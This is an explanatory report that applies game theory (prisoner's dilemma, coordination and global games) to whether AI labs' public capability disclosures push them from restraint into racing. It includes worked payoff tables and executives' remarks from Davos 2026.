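# Public capability disclosures and the risk of tipping AI developers into a race

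## Why one lab's news matters to another lab's pace

A handful of companies, called frontier labs or just labs, build the most capable AI systems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. The labs compete for customers and investors, but several of their leaders say the technology is dangerous enough that everyone would do better to develop it more slowly. A lab that would slow down if its rivals did can't see what is happening inside them, so it has to guess what they will do, and it revises the guess whenever news of their capabilities gets out.

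In this report, a disclosure is any news about a lab's AI capabilities, whether or not the lab meant to publish it. Racing means developing as fast as possible and accepting more risk to do so. Restraint means developing more slowly than a lab could, for the sake of safety. A disclosure could move labs from restraint to racing even though none of them wanted to race, and that shift may greatly increase the risk of catastrophe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents an economic model of competing labs in which that risk is 75.0% when the labs race and 4.1% when they coordinate. These numbers depend on how the model is calibrated and shouldn't be read as forecasts, but the gap between them is very wide.

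### What two lab heads said at Davos

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate for a pause to let regulation and society catch up if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause too. "I think so," he replied, according to Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?* He added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on some minimum standards.

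Hassabis also shared a stage that week with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and suggested that a slightly slower pace might be good but would need coordination. Amodei agreed. *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, published by Transformer, quotes him as saying "I would prefer that"; the automatic transcript from the World Economic Forum has "I prefer your timelines". When the moderator pointed out that he could just slow down, Amodei said no, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" with them. But if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was very confident that the two of them could work that out.

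The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, compare the remarks from the two events and conclude that both companies would like to slow down if the others do too. Robert Wright, who writes Nonzero, was less impressed, arguing that it is easy to offer to pause if everyone else does when no one expects that to happen. Amodei has kept to his condition since. In December 2026 he backed a pause only if it was global, verifiable and included China, according to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. When the heads of several labs called for a slowdown in September 2026, Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, noted that any lab could in theory slow its own models at any time, but the plans depended on the others joining.

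### Two games that sound alike

Transformer and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) both described the executives as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh think that when risk is high, "the problem is coordination, not competition". The distinction matters for disclosure because news about a rival's intentions can change a lab's choice in a coordination game but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

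*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, uses a simple model to derive both games from the same assumptions. If neither side builds the dangerous technology, both get 0. If one side builds it, either that side wins and the other loses, or the technology escapes control and both suffer a disaster. If both build it, each is equally likely to win, and the probability of disaster is the same as with one builder.

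To get actual numbers, suppose that winning is worth 20, losing −20 and disaster −180, and that the chance of disaster is 5%. A lab that races alone then expects 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 180 = 10. The other cells follow in the same way (lab A's payoff comes first):

| Disaster risk 5% | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −28, 10 |
| **A races** | 10, −28 | −9, −9 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (10 rather than 0) or races (−9 rather than −28). B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get −9 each, though each would get 0 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and its only equilibrium, a set of choices from which no lab gains by departing alone, is for both to race.

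Now raise the chance of disaster to 20% and leave everything else as it was.

| Disaster risk 20% | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −52, −20 |
| **A races** | −20, −52 | −36, −36 |

If B holds back, A wants to hold back too, since racing alone now has an expected payoff of −20. But if B races, A still prefers to race (−36 against −52), because the danger already exists and holding back would only give up the chance of winning. So there are two equilibria, one where both hold back and one where both race. This is a coordination game, in which each player wants to do what it expects the others to do. Both labs prefer the equilibrium where they hold back, but they can still end up racing if each expects the other to race.

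The switch between the two games comes where racing alone stops being worthwhile, which with these numbers is at a 10% chance of disaster. This threshold depends only on how bad disaster is compared with how good winning is. If the two are equally large, it is 50%; if disaster is 99 times as bad as winning is good, it is 1%. The post notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of at least 10%, which would put them at or above the threshold in the example. But we don't know how a company weighs extinction against market leadership, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which sets out a similar payoff table in order to dispute it, warns readers not to put much weight on anything but the order of the numbers. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, argues more cautiously that racing is not always the best strategy for states, and treats whether the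 conditions for a moratorium hold today as a separate question.

The model also assumes that a second racer adds no danger, which is doubtful. In a reply to a reader, the post's author says that if the loser's system could cause the disaster too, mutual restraint becomes the only equilibrium at high enough risk. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern in a richer model, where two firms adjust their speed over time and a disaster becomes likelier the further the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. They compare racing with pacing, a form of restraint in which capability advances only as fast as safety. Of the two, only racing is an equilibrium when the hazard (the probability per unit of time of a disaster that harms every lab) is low. Both are equilibria at intermediate levels, and only pacing is when the hazard is high.

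Hassabis's and Amodei's remarks don't settle which game they were describing, because a player in either table would say it prefers both holding back to both racing. The difference is that a lab that was sure the others had paused, and that nobody could punish it for carrying on, would carry on in a prisoner's dilemma but pause in a coordination game. Amodei's stress on enforcement sounds like a prisoner's dilemma with China, since labs in a coordination game need assurance about each other more than they need penalties. His confidence about Hassabis sounds more like a coordination game.

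### Guesses about guesses

In the 20% table, lab A's choice depends on the probability *q* it assigns to B holding back. Holding back gives A an expected payoff of −52(1 − *q*), and racing gives it −20*q* − 36(1 − *q*), so A does better by holding back only if *q* is above 4/9, or about 44%. News that lowers A's estimate from 60% to 40% therefore leads A to race, even though the danger and the prize haven't changed. In the 5% table, such news can't change A's choice, because racing is better by 10 if B holds back and by 19 if B races.

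Economists call actions strategic complements when they become more attractive to one player the more others take them. Racing fits this description in both tables. Its advantage rises from 10 to 19 in one and from −20 to +16 in the other, the coordination game. The advantage changes sign only in the coordination game, so only there can B's choice reverse A's. Complements also work in the other direction. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (UChicago News) describes research in which, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and safely, its competitors should slow down too.

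The problem is harder because B is making the same calculation about A. Whether B holds back depends on what B expects of A, which depends on what B thinks A expects of B, and so on. Common knowledge would end this regress. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This is easy to confuse with a fact that everyone merely knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which each student arrives knowing that the instructor will be late, but may think she is the only one who knows. When a student says it out loud, no one learns anything new about the instructor, but everyone now knows that the others know too.

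Something similar could happen among labs. Suppose each has privately worked out that a rival's unreleased model can do most of the work of an AI researcher. As long as each thinks the others haven't noticed, it may see no reason to expect a scramble. Then the rival publishes a score that proves it. The labs learn little about the model, but each now has to expect the others to be reconsidering their pace, and knows that the others expect the same of it. So even stale news can change behavior once it is public. (The theory of global games deals with the messier case where each player sees the facts with some error.)

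### What a disclosure can reveal

News of a lab's capabilities gets out in several ways:

- An announcement, such as the launch of a new model or a claimed breakthrough.
- A leak, when an employee or an internal document gives away something the lab meant to keep quiet.
- A benchmark score, meaning a result on a standard test. In the week of the Davos meeting, Wright wrote that every day seemed to bring a new "best" on some measure; that day's was a mathematics milestone for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro.
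- A safety warning. The same week OpenAI said that its newest coding agent could give cyberattackers new power. Later in the year Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing, and warned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported.
- A report to a regulator, which rivals may never see. Hassabis has proposed that labs share new models with a US standards body 30 days before launch, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*.

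Labs publish less of their research than they used to. Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* describes companies keeping private what they might once have shared. Rivals therefore have less information about each other's work, and presumably infer more from whatever labs do disclose.

A rival can learn three things from a disclosure: how far the sender has got, how dangerous the technology is, and whether the sender is slowing down. Each affects a different part of the payoff tables, though people tend to treat them as one. Evidence of danger changes the probability of disaster, so it can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, where restraint can be a lab's best choice. Reassuring evidence can do the reverse. Evidence that the sender is slowing down raises *q*, which helps only if the labs are already in a coordination game.

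News of the sender's progress changes the odds of winning, and its effect is the least obvious. Suppose, using the 20% table, that A learns B is well ahead and now puts its own chance of winning a race at 20% instead of 50%. Racing now appeals less to A, so it will hold back if it is at least 24% confident that B will too. B, with an 80% chance of winning, now needs to be at least 56% confident that A will hold back. In this toy model, the news reduces how confident the laggard must be to hold back, and increases it for the leader. A model in which the laggard could catch up by cutting corners might well give a different answer.

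Real disclosures usually combine several messages. When a lab warns that its systems may soon improve themselves, it tells rivals both that the technology is dangerous and that the lab is close to achieving this. If it also calls for a pause, rivals have to decide whether to believe that it will slow down itself. One rival might take the warning as a reason for care and another as a reason to hurry.

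There are roughly four positions on how one lab's disclosures affect other labs' pace. The first is that disclosure tips labs into racing, because public news of one lab's progress leads every lab to expect the others to speed up. The second is that openness helps labs hold back, because a lab that can see its rivals' progress has less reason to fear a hidden lead; Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal capabilities. The third is that disclosure changes little, because the labs are already racing for money and position. The fourth is that the effect depends on who speaks and through which channel, so a chief executive's boast, a leaked memo and a confidential report to a regulator could convey the same fact but lead rivals to respond quite differently.

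## How labs choose when each sees the situation imperfectly

At a 20% risk of disaster, the two labs in the payoff table had two equilibria, and we can't predict from the payoffs which one will occur. Economists who study currency crises faced the same problem. Morris and Shin (1998), in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, point out that Europe's exchange rate system was vulnerable to attack for at least two years before speculators brought it down. Each speculator wanted to sell if enough others sold, but a theory of self-fulfilling beliefs can't explain why they sold when they did or predict whether higher trading costs would have stopped them.

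Their solution was a global game, a type of model that Carlsson and van Damme had introduced five years earlier in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993). Players don't know exactly which game they are in, because each sees the facts with some error. They have to guess both what is true and what the others have seen. Surprisingly, this uncertainty often reduces the number of equilibria.

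The AI-race models that Fudenberg and Koh survey include one-off races, races between labs with hidden capabilities, and races that unfold over time, but no global game. The assumptions below therefore come from work on investors and currency traders, and they may not suit AI developers.

### The payoffs

Let ℓ be the share of the other labs that race, and let θ be the state, the underlying fact that labs observe imperfectly. Here θ measures how attractive racing is. A lab that races instead of holding back gains

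θ − (1 − ℓ).

If θ is 0.6, for example, a lab that races loses 0.4 when nobody else races and gains 0.6 when everybody does. A lab does best to hold back whatever its rivals do if θ is below 0, and to race whatever they do if θ is above 1. Between 0 and 1, the labs play a coordination game, with one equilibrium where all race and another where all hold back. Morris and Shin (2000) introduce the theory in *Global Games* with the same payoffs, which they take from Carlsson and van Damme, but their players choose whether to invest.

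In that example, everyone is better off when everyone invests, which doesn't fit an AI race. Suppose instead that racing also harms the other labs, so that each lab loses e·ℓ when a share ℓ of its rivals race, where e is above 1. A lab bears this loss whether or not it races, so its gain from racing is still θ − (1 − ℓ) and its incentives don't change. But the loss does change which outcome the labs prefer. If all hold back, each gets 0, and if all race, each gets θ − e. Mutual restraint is therefore better for everyone whenever θ is below e, which includes every θ below 1.

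| State | What one lab should do | What is best for all labs |
|---|---|---|
| θ below 0 | Hold back, whatever the others do | All hold back |
| θ from 0 to 1 | Match the others | All hold back |
| θ from 1 to e | Race, whatever the others do | All hold back |
| θ above e | Race, whatever the others do | All race |

When θ is between 1 and e, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so labs that are unsure of θ may also be unsure which of the two games they are playing.

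The loss also makes what labs say less trustworthy. A racing lab does better if its rivals hold back, so a lab wants to persuade them to hold back whether or not it plans to race. Morris and Shin study a two-player game with a side payoff of this kind and conclude that the players can't reach the best outcome just by truthfully announcing their signals, though vaguer talk may still help.

### Eliminating choices from both ends

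Now suppose that no lab observes θ directly. Each gets a private signal, x = θ + noise, perhaps from its own experiments or from tests of an unreleased model. The noise is independent across labs and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of, say, 0.1. The labs have no other information, such as announcements or benchmark scores, and before its signal arrives, each lab considers every value of θ equally likely. A lab's best estimate of both θ and a rival's signal is then x, but the standard deviation for the rival's signal is 0.14 rather than 0.1, because both signals contain noise.

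A lab with a signal above 1 will race, and a lab with a signal below 0 will hold back, whatever it expects its rivals to do. Every lab can work this out. A lab with a signal of 0.95 would expect to lose 0.05 by racing if it could count on all its rivals to hold back. But there is a 36% chance that any given rival has a signal above 1 and will race. The lab should therefore expect at least 36% of its rivals to race, which makes its expected gain from racing at least 0.95 − 0.64 = 0.31. So it races too, and the same reasoning applies to every signal down to about 0.85.

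Once every lab has worked out that those with signals above 0.85 will race, a lab with a signal of 0.80 has to race too, and the cutoff drops to 0.75. The same reasoning applies to low signals. A lab with a signal of 0.05 knows that many of its rivals have signals below 0 and will hold back, so it holds back too.

| Round | Labs must race above | Labs must hold back below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
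| 2 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Limit | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two cutoffs meet at a threshold of 1/2. A lab races if its assessment of the state is above this threshold and holds back if it is below. Less noise makes the steps shorter but doesn't change the threshold. Oyama (2023), in *Global Games I*, calls this process contagion because choices that are obvious at extreme signals spread to signals where they weren't obvious.

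This assumes little about the labs' trust in each other. Each lab assumes only that the others won't choose an action that leaves them worse off whatever happens, that they assume the same about it, and so on. It doesn't have to assume that the others are playing some equilibrium.

The labs race whenever θ is above 1/2, although all of them would prefer mutual restraint for any θ up to e. When θ is between 1/2 and 1, they could have held back without any enforcement if each had been sure the others would do the same.

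### Why the threshold is one half

If a lab's signal is exactly at the threshold, only rivals with higher signals race, so the share of rivals that race, ℓ, depends on the lab's rank. The lab learns something about θ from its signal but nothing about its rank, because it has no other information about θ. If there are five labs, it is equally likely to have any rank, so the number of rivals that race is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. With a very large number of labs, every value of ℓ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The average share is 1/2 in both cases, so the lab's expected gain from racing is x − 1/2, and it is indifferent only if its signal x is 1/2.

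A lab further from the threshold should not treat all shares of racing rivals as equally likely. With a signal of 0.7, it should expect about 92% of its rivals to race. But it would still race if it did treat all shares as equally likely, and Morris and Shin use this to simplify the decision. A player can estimate θ from its signal, assume that every value of ℓ is equally likely, and choose the best action on that basis. This always gives the same action as the full analysis, so lab executives wouldn't have to reason through endless layers of beliefs to make the choice the model predicts.

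Carlsson and van Damme show that two players with two actions each end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium as the noise in their private estimates approaches zero. If the players are alike, this is the equilibrium whose action does better against an opponent who is equally likely to take either action. In the table with a 20% risk of disaster, holding back against such an opponent gives an average of −26 and racing gives −28, so restraint is narrowly risk-dominant. With those payoffs, restraint remains risk-dominant until the disaster risk falls to about 18%. Between 10% and 18%, both labs holding back is an equilibrium if they know the risk exactly, but labs with slightly noisy private estimates would race.

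### Why a little doubt matters so much

Even a tiny error in the labs' signals can remove an equilibrium. Suppose the labs follow a convention of holding back at every signal up to 0.8. A lab with a signal of exactly 0.8 expects half of its rivals to be above that threshold, so it gains 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 by racing. If the labs lowered the threshold to 0.7, a lab at 0.7 would also gain by racing. Only a threshold of 1/2 avoids this problem. If everyone knew θ exactly, and knew that everyone did, each lab would know which side of the threshold its rivals were on, and a threshold of 0.8 would work.

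Noise destroys common knowledge even when every lab is well informed. Suppose two labs both have a signal of 0.6 and the standard deviation of the noise is only 0.02. Each lab is at least 99% sure that θ is below 0.8, where mutual restraint ought to be possible. Each is also at least 99% sure that both of them are that sure, and the same holds one level further up. Both labs still race. This example mirrors one in Morris and Shin, in which the players fail to invest. Smaller noise adds more of these levels, but never the infinite number that common knowledge requires.

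Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, reached a similar conclusion from a simpler story. Two players would both gain from a bold plan if conditions are good, but a player who tries it alone loses heavily. Only one of them, say Ann, learns what the conditions are. If they are good, her computer automatically e-mails Bob's, and the two computers keep confirming each other's messages until one gets lost. Each message has only a small chance of being lost. If Bob hears nothing, conditions are probably bad, so he plays safe. If Ann's first message gets no answer, either the message or the reply was lost. It is slightly more likely to be the message, in which case Bob has heard nothing, so Ann plays safe too. Bob should then also play safe if his first reply gets no answer. The same reasoning applies to every later message, so both players play safe even after a hundred confirmations.

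*Faulty Communication* later found that the conclusion holds with more realistic timing, and with more than two players who meet publicly but never all together. This suggests that a chain of private assurances between AI labs, however long, may not replace one meeting that everyone attends. Real executives might well go ahead after a few confirmations, though, and we can learn only from experiments how far people reason in such games.

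### What θ could stand for

For the model to work, a higher θ must make racing more attractive, and a lab's signal about θ must be informative about what its rivals have seen.

One candidate is how close the prize is, for instance how soon some lab will have AI that can do AI research. This meets the requirement about attractiveness, since a short race is easier to justify than a long one. It meets the other requirement less well, because closeness partly depends on the individual lab. A lab that learns it is a year from the prize learns little about its rivals.

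The ease of the next advance fits better. When a lab finds that a training method works unexpectedly well, it learns something about the technology, and competitors working on similar lines have probably found the same or soon will. The lab's good news is therefore also evidence that its rivals have had good news, which drives the contagion. The labs' errors might not be independent, though. If they all misread the same kind of experiment, they will all be wrong about θ in the same direction. This doesn't change the threshold, but they could then all start racing over an advance that turns out to be illusory.

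θ could also stand for the hazard, with the sign reversed, so that more danger means a lower θ. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has a game that can be read this way. A player who always develops safely earns 59 against another safe player and 5.4 against an unsafe one. A player who always develops unsafely earns 121.6 and 68 respectively, multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. If the risk of disaster is below 51.5%, only unsafe development by both is an equilibrium. Above 92.1%, only safe development is. In between, both are. Treating the opponent as equally likely to be safe or unsafe puts the switch at about 66%, so for a wide range of risks below that, players with slightly noisy private estimates would develop unsafely although mutual safety is an equilibrium.

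In that game only the unsafe player bears the loss from disaster, whereas in the earlier 20% table the disaster hits both labs. When both labs are hit, holding back against a rival that races is worse than joining in at any disaster risk short of 100%. There is then no state in which restraint is best whatever the others do, so the elimination from below never starts. *Monotone Global Games* (Hoffmann and Sabarwal, 2018) shows that one extreme region can be enough for contagion, but it only spreads the action that is best in that region whatever the others do. The elimination would therefore still force labs to race above the threshold, but it would no longer force them to hold back below it, and racing at every signal would remain an equilibrium.

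How much this matters depends on whether lab leaders can imagine evidence so alarming that they would stop even if their rivals carried on. If they all consider such evidence possible, however unlikely, and know this about each other, restraint can spread from that extreme case to less alarming ones.

A single θ is a simplification, because an advance that brings the prize closer can also increase the hazard, which makes racing less attractive. The theory can handle this for two labs, since Carlsson and van Damme allow all eight payoffs in the table to vary separately, each observed with its own error. The general results are weaker for more than two labs.

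### A few unequal labs

Global games often have a vast number of identical players, while perhaps five labs matter at the frontier of AI, and they differ considerably. If the labs are alike and the gain from racing is θ − (1 − ℓ), the number of labs doesn't affect the threshold, which is 1/2 whether there are two or a million.

But luck matters more when there are few labs. Suppose θ is 0.55 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so that each lab has a 69% chance of getting a signal above 1/2. Among a million labs, about 69% will race. With two labs, both race 48% of the time, neither does 10% of the time, and only one does 43% of the time. An observer could easily mistake that last outcome for a difference in character between the two companies.

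The formula also assumes that each additional racer adds the same amount to the pressure on everyone else. A more realistic assumption may be that one racing rival is enough to undermine restraint, as Hassabis implied when he said that a partial pause would be no use. Suppose the gain from racing is θ − 1 if no rival races and θ if at least one does. A lab at the threshold among *n* labs thinks there is only a 1 in *n* chance that none of its rivals has a higher signal, so the threshold falls to 1/*n*, which is still 1/2 for two labs but only 1/5 for five. Morris and Shin have a three-player example with a threshold of (1 + *z*)/3, where *z* is 0 if one other player's action counts for as much as two. Under this assumption, a new entrant makes restraint harder to sustain even if it is no more reckless than the other labs.

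Unequal labs are harder to analyse, but there is a simple rule when there are only two. Each lab needs some minimum confidence in the other's restraint before it holds back itself, and restraint is risk-dominant if the two minimums add up to less than 100%. In the 20% table, the sum is 89% for equal labs and 80% when one lab has an 80% chance of winning (24% for the laggard and 56% for the leader). So in this toy model, a clear lead makes restraint slightly more robust overall.

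With more than two unequal labs, the outcome can depend on who is better informed. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner proved that for any number of players and actions, if actions are strategic complements, a single outcome remains as the noise in players' information shrinks towards zero, but the details of the noise may determine which outcome it is. *Does One Soros Make a Difference?* (Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2004) gives an example with one large currency trader and many small ones. The large trader's presence makes the small ones more aggressive, and attacks become more common as its information improves relative to theirs. It isn't clear whether a large, well-informed lab would make racing more or less likely. Restraint may be the choice that needs a critical mass among labs, as attacking does in a currency crisis, and in that case such a lab could make the others more willing to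 hold back.

The choice between "race" and "hold back" is too crude for unequal labs. In the pacing equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh describe, a lab that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up, while the leader stops and waits for safety research. In their model, the follower adds no danger until then. The threat of a future race can also restrain labs today, but the global game leaves this out because its players choose only once, simultaneously. Morris and Shin treat the global game as a benchmark, since repeated play and other institutions often allow players to do better.

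### When a rival's lead discourages

The analysis so far assumes that racing becomes more attractive to a lab when others race. It is quite possible that racing instead becomes less attractive as more labs do it, in which case economists would call the labs' decisions to race strategic substitutes. Fudenberg and Koh cite research from the 1980s on patent-style races in which laggards become discouraged, and a lab that thinks it has already lost might prefer to save its money.

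Suppose the gain from racing were θ − ℓ. Labs with signals above 1 would still race, and labs with signals below 0 would still hold back. But a lab with a signal of 0.95 now hesitates because too many rivals might race, and it would be reassured only by knowing that some will hold back. The only labs certain to hold back have signals below 0, and if the noise is small, none of its rivals will have a signal near that range, so the elimination stalls after the first round.

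In *Notes on Strategic Substitutes and Complements in Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2005) calculate how much noise elimination needs under strategic substitutes, using a closely related game where each player's payoff depends on its own signal. If the players have only private signals and others' actions have as large an effect as they do here, elimination leads to a single outcome only if the standard deviation of the noise is at least 0.56, more than half the width of the contested range. Below about 0.28, there isn't even an equilibrium in which all players use the same threshold. The argument therefore works for substitutes only when the labs are badly informed, whereas for complements it works however accurate their information is.

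Harrison proves in *Global games with strategic substitutes* that if the players' payoffs differ, there is again a single equilibrium as the noise vanishes. The players then have different thresholds, in an order that depends on how their payoffs differ. Among labs, the one with the most to gain would start racing at a lower θ, and the others would hold back, at least for a while. The leader's progress could also provoke a close second to race while discouraging a distant fifth. Hoffmann and Sabarwal's method covers such mixed responses, and even a player that switches from one response to the other as the state changes, but its conditions become stricter with each added player.

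## The case that public disclosures push labs into racing

The discussion so far has assumed that each lab knows only what its own experiments showed. In reality, labs also read each other's launch posts and benchmark tables, and they know their rivals do too. Public news changes a lab's estimate of how attractive racing is, and the lab can infer that every rival's estimate has probably moved the same way. A lab that cares what its rivals will do should respond to both changes, so it reacts more strongly than the content of the news alone would justify. This is the main reason to think that disclosure can tip labs into racing.

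Before the current race began, Bostrom warned in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could tighten the competition around the arrival of advanced AI. In an earlier model of an AI race by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, better information about rivals can increase the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, used to think that announcing milestones toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make rivals race harder, but he now expects them to race about as hard as they can anyway.

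### Adding news that everyone sees

Global games make the argument more exact. As before, a lab gains θ − (1 − ℓ) by racing when a share ℓ of its rivals race, and each lab has a private signal x whose noise has standard deviation σ. Now there is also public news. Given only the news, θ is normally distributed around y with standard deviation τ. A high y means the news makes racing look attractive, and a low τ means the news is precise.

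Morris and Shin solve this version of the game too. A lab combines its two sources into a best estimate of θ:

best estimate = (σ²y + τ²x) / (σ² + τ²).

The more precise source gets more weight. Suppose every lab races if its best estimate is above some threshold k, and consider a lab whose estimate is exactly k. It expects its rivals' private signals to center on k. But a rival's estimate also includes the news, so the rival races if its private signal is above k + (σ²/τ²)(k − y). When the news is above k, this cutoff is below k, so the lab expects more than half of its rivals to race. Working through the normal distributions, the expected share of rivals that hold back is

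Φ(√γ·(k − y)), where γ = (σ²/τ⁴)·(σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²)

and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The lab's expected gain from racing is k minus this share. At the threshold the gain has to be zero, which gives

k = Φ(√γ·(k − y)).

γ measures how much the news helps a lab guess what its rivals will do. It rises when the news gets more precise or the labs' private information gets worse. If private information is nearly perfect, γ is close to zero and the threshold returns to 1/2. As k increases, the right-hand side of the equation increases at a rate of at most √(γ/2π). So if γ is no more than 2π, or about 6.28, the two sides are equal only once, and there is a single threshold for every y. If γ is larger, some values of y have several.

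### A worked example

If σ and τ are both 0.5, the news is as precise as a lab's own evidence, γ is 8/3, and the threshold is unique. With neutral news (y = 0.5), the threshold is 0.50, so half of the labs race if θ is 0.5.

Now a lab launches an impressive model, and y rises to 0.7. The news overstates θ by less than half a standard deviation. The threshold falls to about 0.21, since 1.63 × (0.21 − 0.7) = −0.80 and Φ(−0.80) = 0.21. A lab's best estimate is the average of 0.7 and its private signal, so it races if that signal is above about −0.27, as it is for 94% of labs.

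| News (y) | Threshold (k) | Share racing | Share racing if the threshold stayed at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1% | 21% |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 6% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 94% | 66% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 99% | 79% |

The last column can be read more naturally as the share of labs that would race if every lab received the same news secretly and believed that no rival had. So when y rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the content of the news adds about 16 percentage points to the share that races, and making it public adds another 28. With only two labs, the chance that both race rises from 25% to 88% if the news is public, but to 43% if it is secret.

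The lab at the new threshold has a private signal below zero, so its own evidence suggests holding back whatever other labs do. Even after taking the news into account, it estimates θ at only 0.21. It is willing to race because it expects about 79% of its rivals to race.

Morris and Shin call the extra influence of public news the publicity multiplier. It is the fall in a lab's private signal needed to offset a small rise in y, divided by the fall that would be needed if the lab cared only about θ. In this example the multiplier is about 4.7 when the news is neutral. It is largest just before γ reaches 2π.

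Public news can push even well-informed labs into racing, although they have little reason to consult it about θ. Suppose that private noise is only 0.02, τ is 0.1 and θ is 0.47. Each lab then gives the news less than 4% of the weight in its best estimate, but if y rises from 0.50 to 0.55, the share of labs that race rises from about 7% to about 98%. The same news delivered secretly would raise it only to 8%. The labs' signals are tightly bunched, so a small drop in the threshold, from 0.50 to 0.43, puts it below nearly all of them. This happens only when θ is in the narrow band between those thresholds. Also, if private information improves fast enough relative to the news, the threshold returns to 1/2.

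Morris and Shin mention a study by Michael Chwe that offers some evidence that real people react to publicity in this way. Chwe studied advertising during the Super Bowl, where the price per viewer is exceptionally high. He found that the advertisers who pay extra for large audiences sell goods that people want partly because others have them, such as beer or the Apple Macintosh, rather than goods like batteries. Viewers of those advertisements learn that everyone else has seen them too. But a consumer choosing a beer is very different from a board deciding how much risk to accept.

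### Two kinds of tipping

In the example with σ = τ = 0.5, the labs tip because the threshold shifts. Each value of y has one threshold, and a moderate change in the news moves it past many labs at once. The resulting change in the labs' behavior is large but smooth, and someone who knew the numbers could predict it.

More precise news allows more abrupt changes in racing, because it can produce several equilibria. If σ stays at 0.5 and τ falls to 0.3, γ rises to about 24. With y at 0.5, the equation now has three solutions: 0.0075, 0.5 and 0.9925. If θ is 0.5, nearly every lab races at the lowest threshold, half do at the middle one and almost none do at the highest. The middle solution is unstable, because if labs expected slightly more racing than it implies, each would keep lowering its threshold until it reached the lowest one. The model doesn't determine which equilibrium the labs will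 play, which is the problem global games were meant to solve.

There are several equilibrium thresholds whenever the news, y, is between about 0.36 and 0.64. Suppose the labs have been holding back and y is 0.60. Restraint is still an equilibrium, and with θ at 0.5, fewer than 1% of labs race. If y rises to 0.65, that equilibrium disappears, leaving only a threshold below 0.001, and practically all labs race. With the less precise news of the earlier example, the same increase in y would raise the share of labs that race from 81% to 89%.

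Labs can also jump from one equilibrium to another without learning anything about θ. Economists call a public event a "sunspot" if it coordinates people's expectations but has no bearing on the facts. A chief executive's boastful post could work this way if each lab expected the others to treat it as a signal to start racing.

If disclosures tip labs by shifting thresholds, bigger news should produce bigger reactions fairly reliably, but if labs jump between equilibria, similar news might do nothing in March and start a race in June. Jumps may also be harder to undo. If labs keep doing what they have been doing for as long as it remains an equilibrium, a race that starts when y passes 0.64 won't stop until y falls below 0.36. A game played only once can't justify that assumption about habit. According to the equation, with τ at 0.3, there is a single threshold again if private noise falls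 below about 0.28, so better internal testing at every lab could rule out jumps, at least in this model.

### Whether overreaction does harm

*Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) studies overreaction in a simpler setting, where players choose a point on a scale instead of one of two actions. For labs, this could be how fast to go. Each player wants to be close to both θ and the other players, with a weight r between 0 and 1 on being close to the others. If public and private information are equally precise, a player who cares only about θ gives each half the weight. The public signal's share rises to two-thirds when r is 0.5 and to 80% when r is 0.75.

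Every player in this model is rational. If the private and public signals are equally precise, a player gives its private signal half the weight when estimating θ, a quarter when guessing the average estimate, and an eighth when guessing the average guess. The further a player reasons about others, the more it has to rely on the public signal. An error in that signal therefore affects everybody's choice more than it should. Morris and Shin show that if players already have good private information, making public information somewhat more precise can leave them worse off on average.

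Commentators took this as an argument against transparency at central banks. Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, replied that the harm requires implausible conditions. Players must care more about matching each other than about matching θ, and the public signal's noise must have more than eight times the variance of the private noise. This threshold is eight when r = 0.75 and higher for any other r. If the public signal is as precise as the private ones, players always do better with it than without it.

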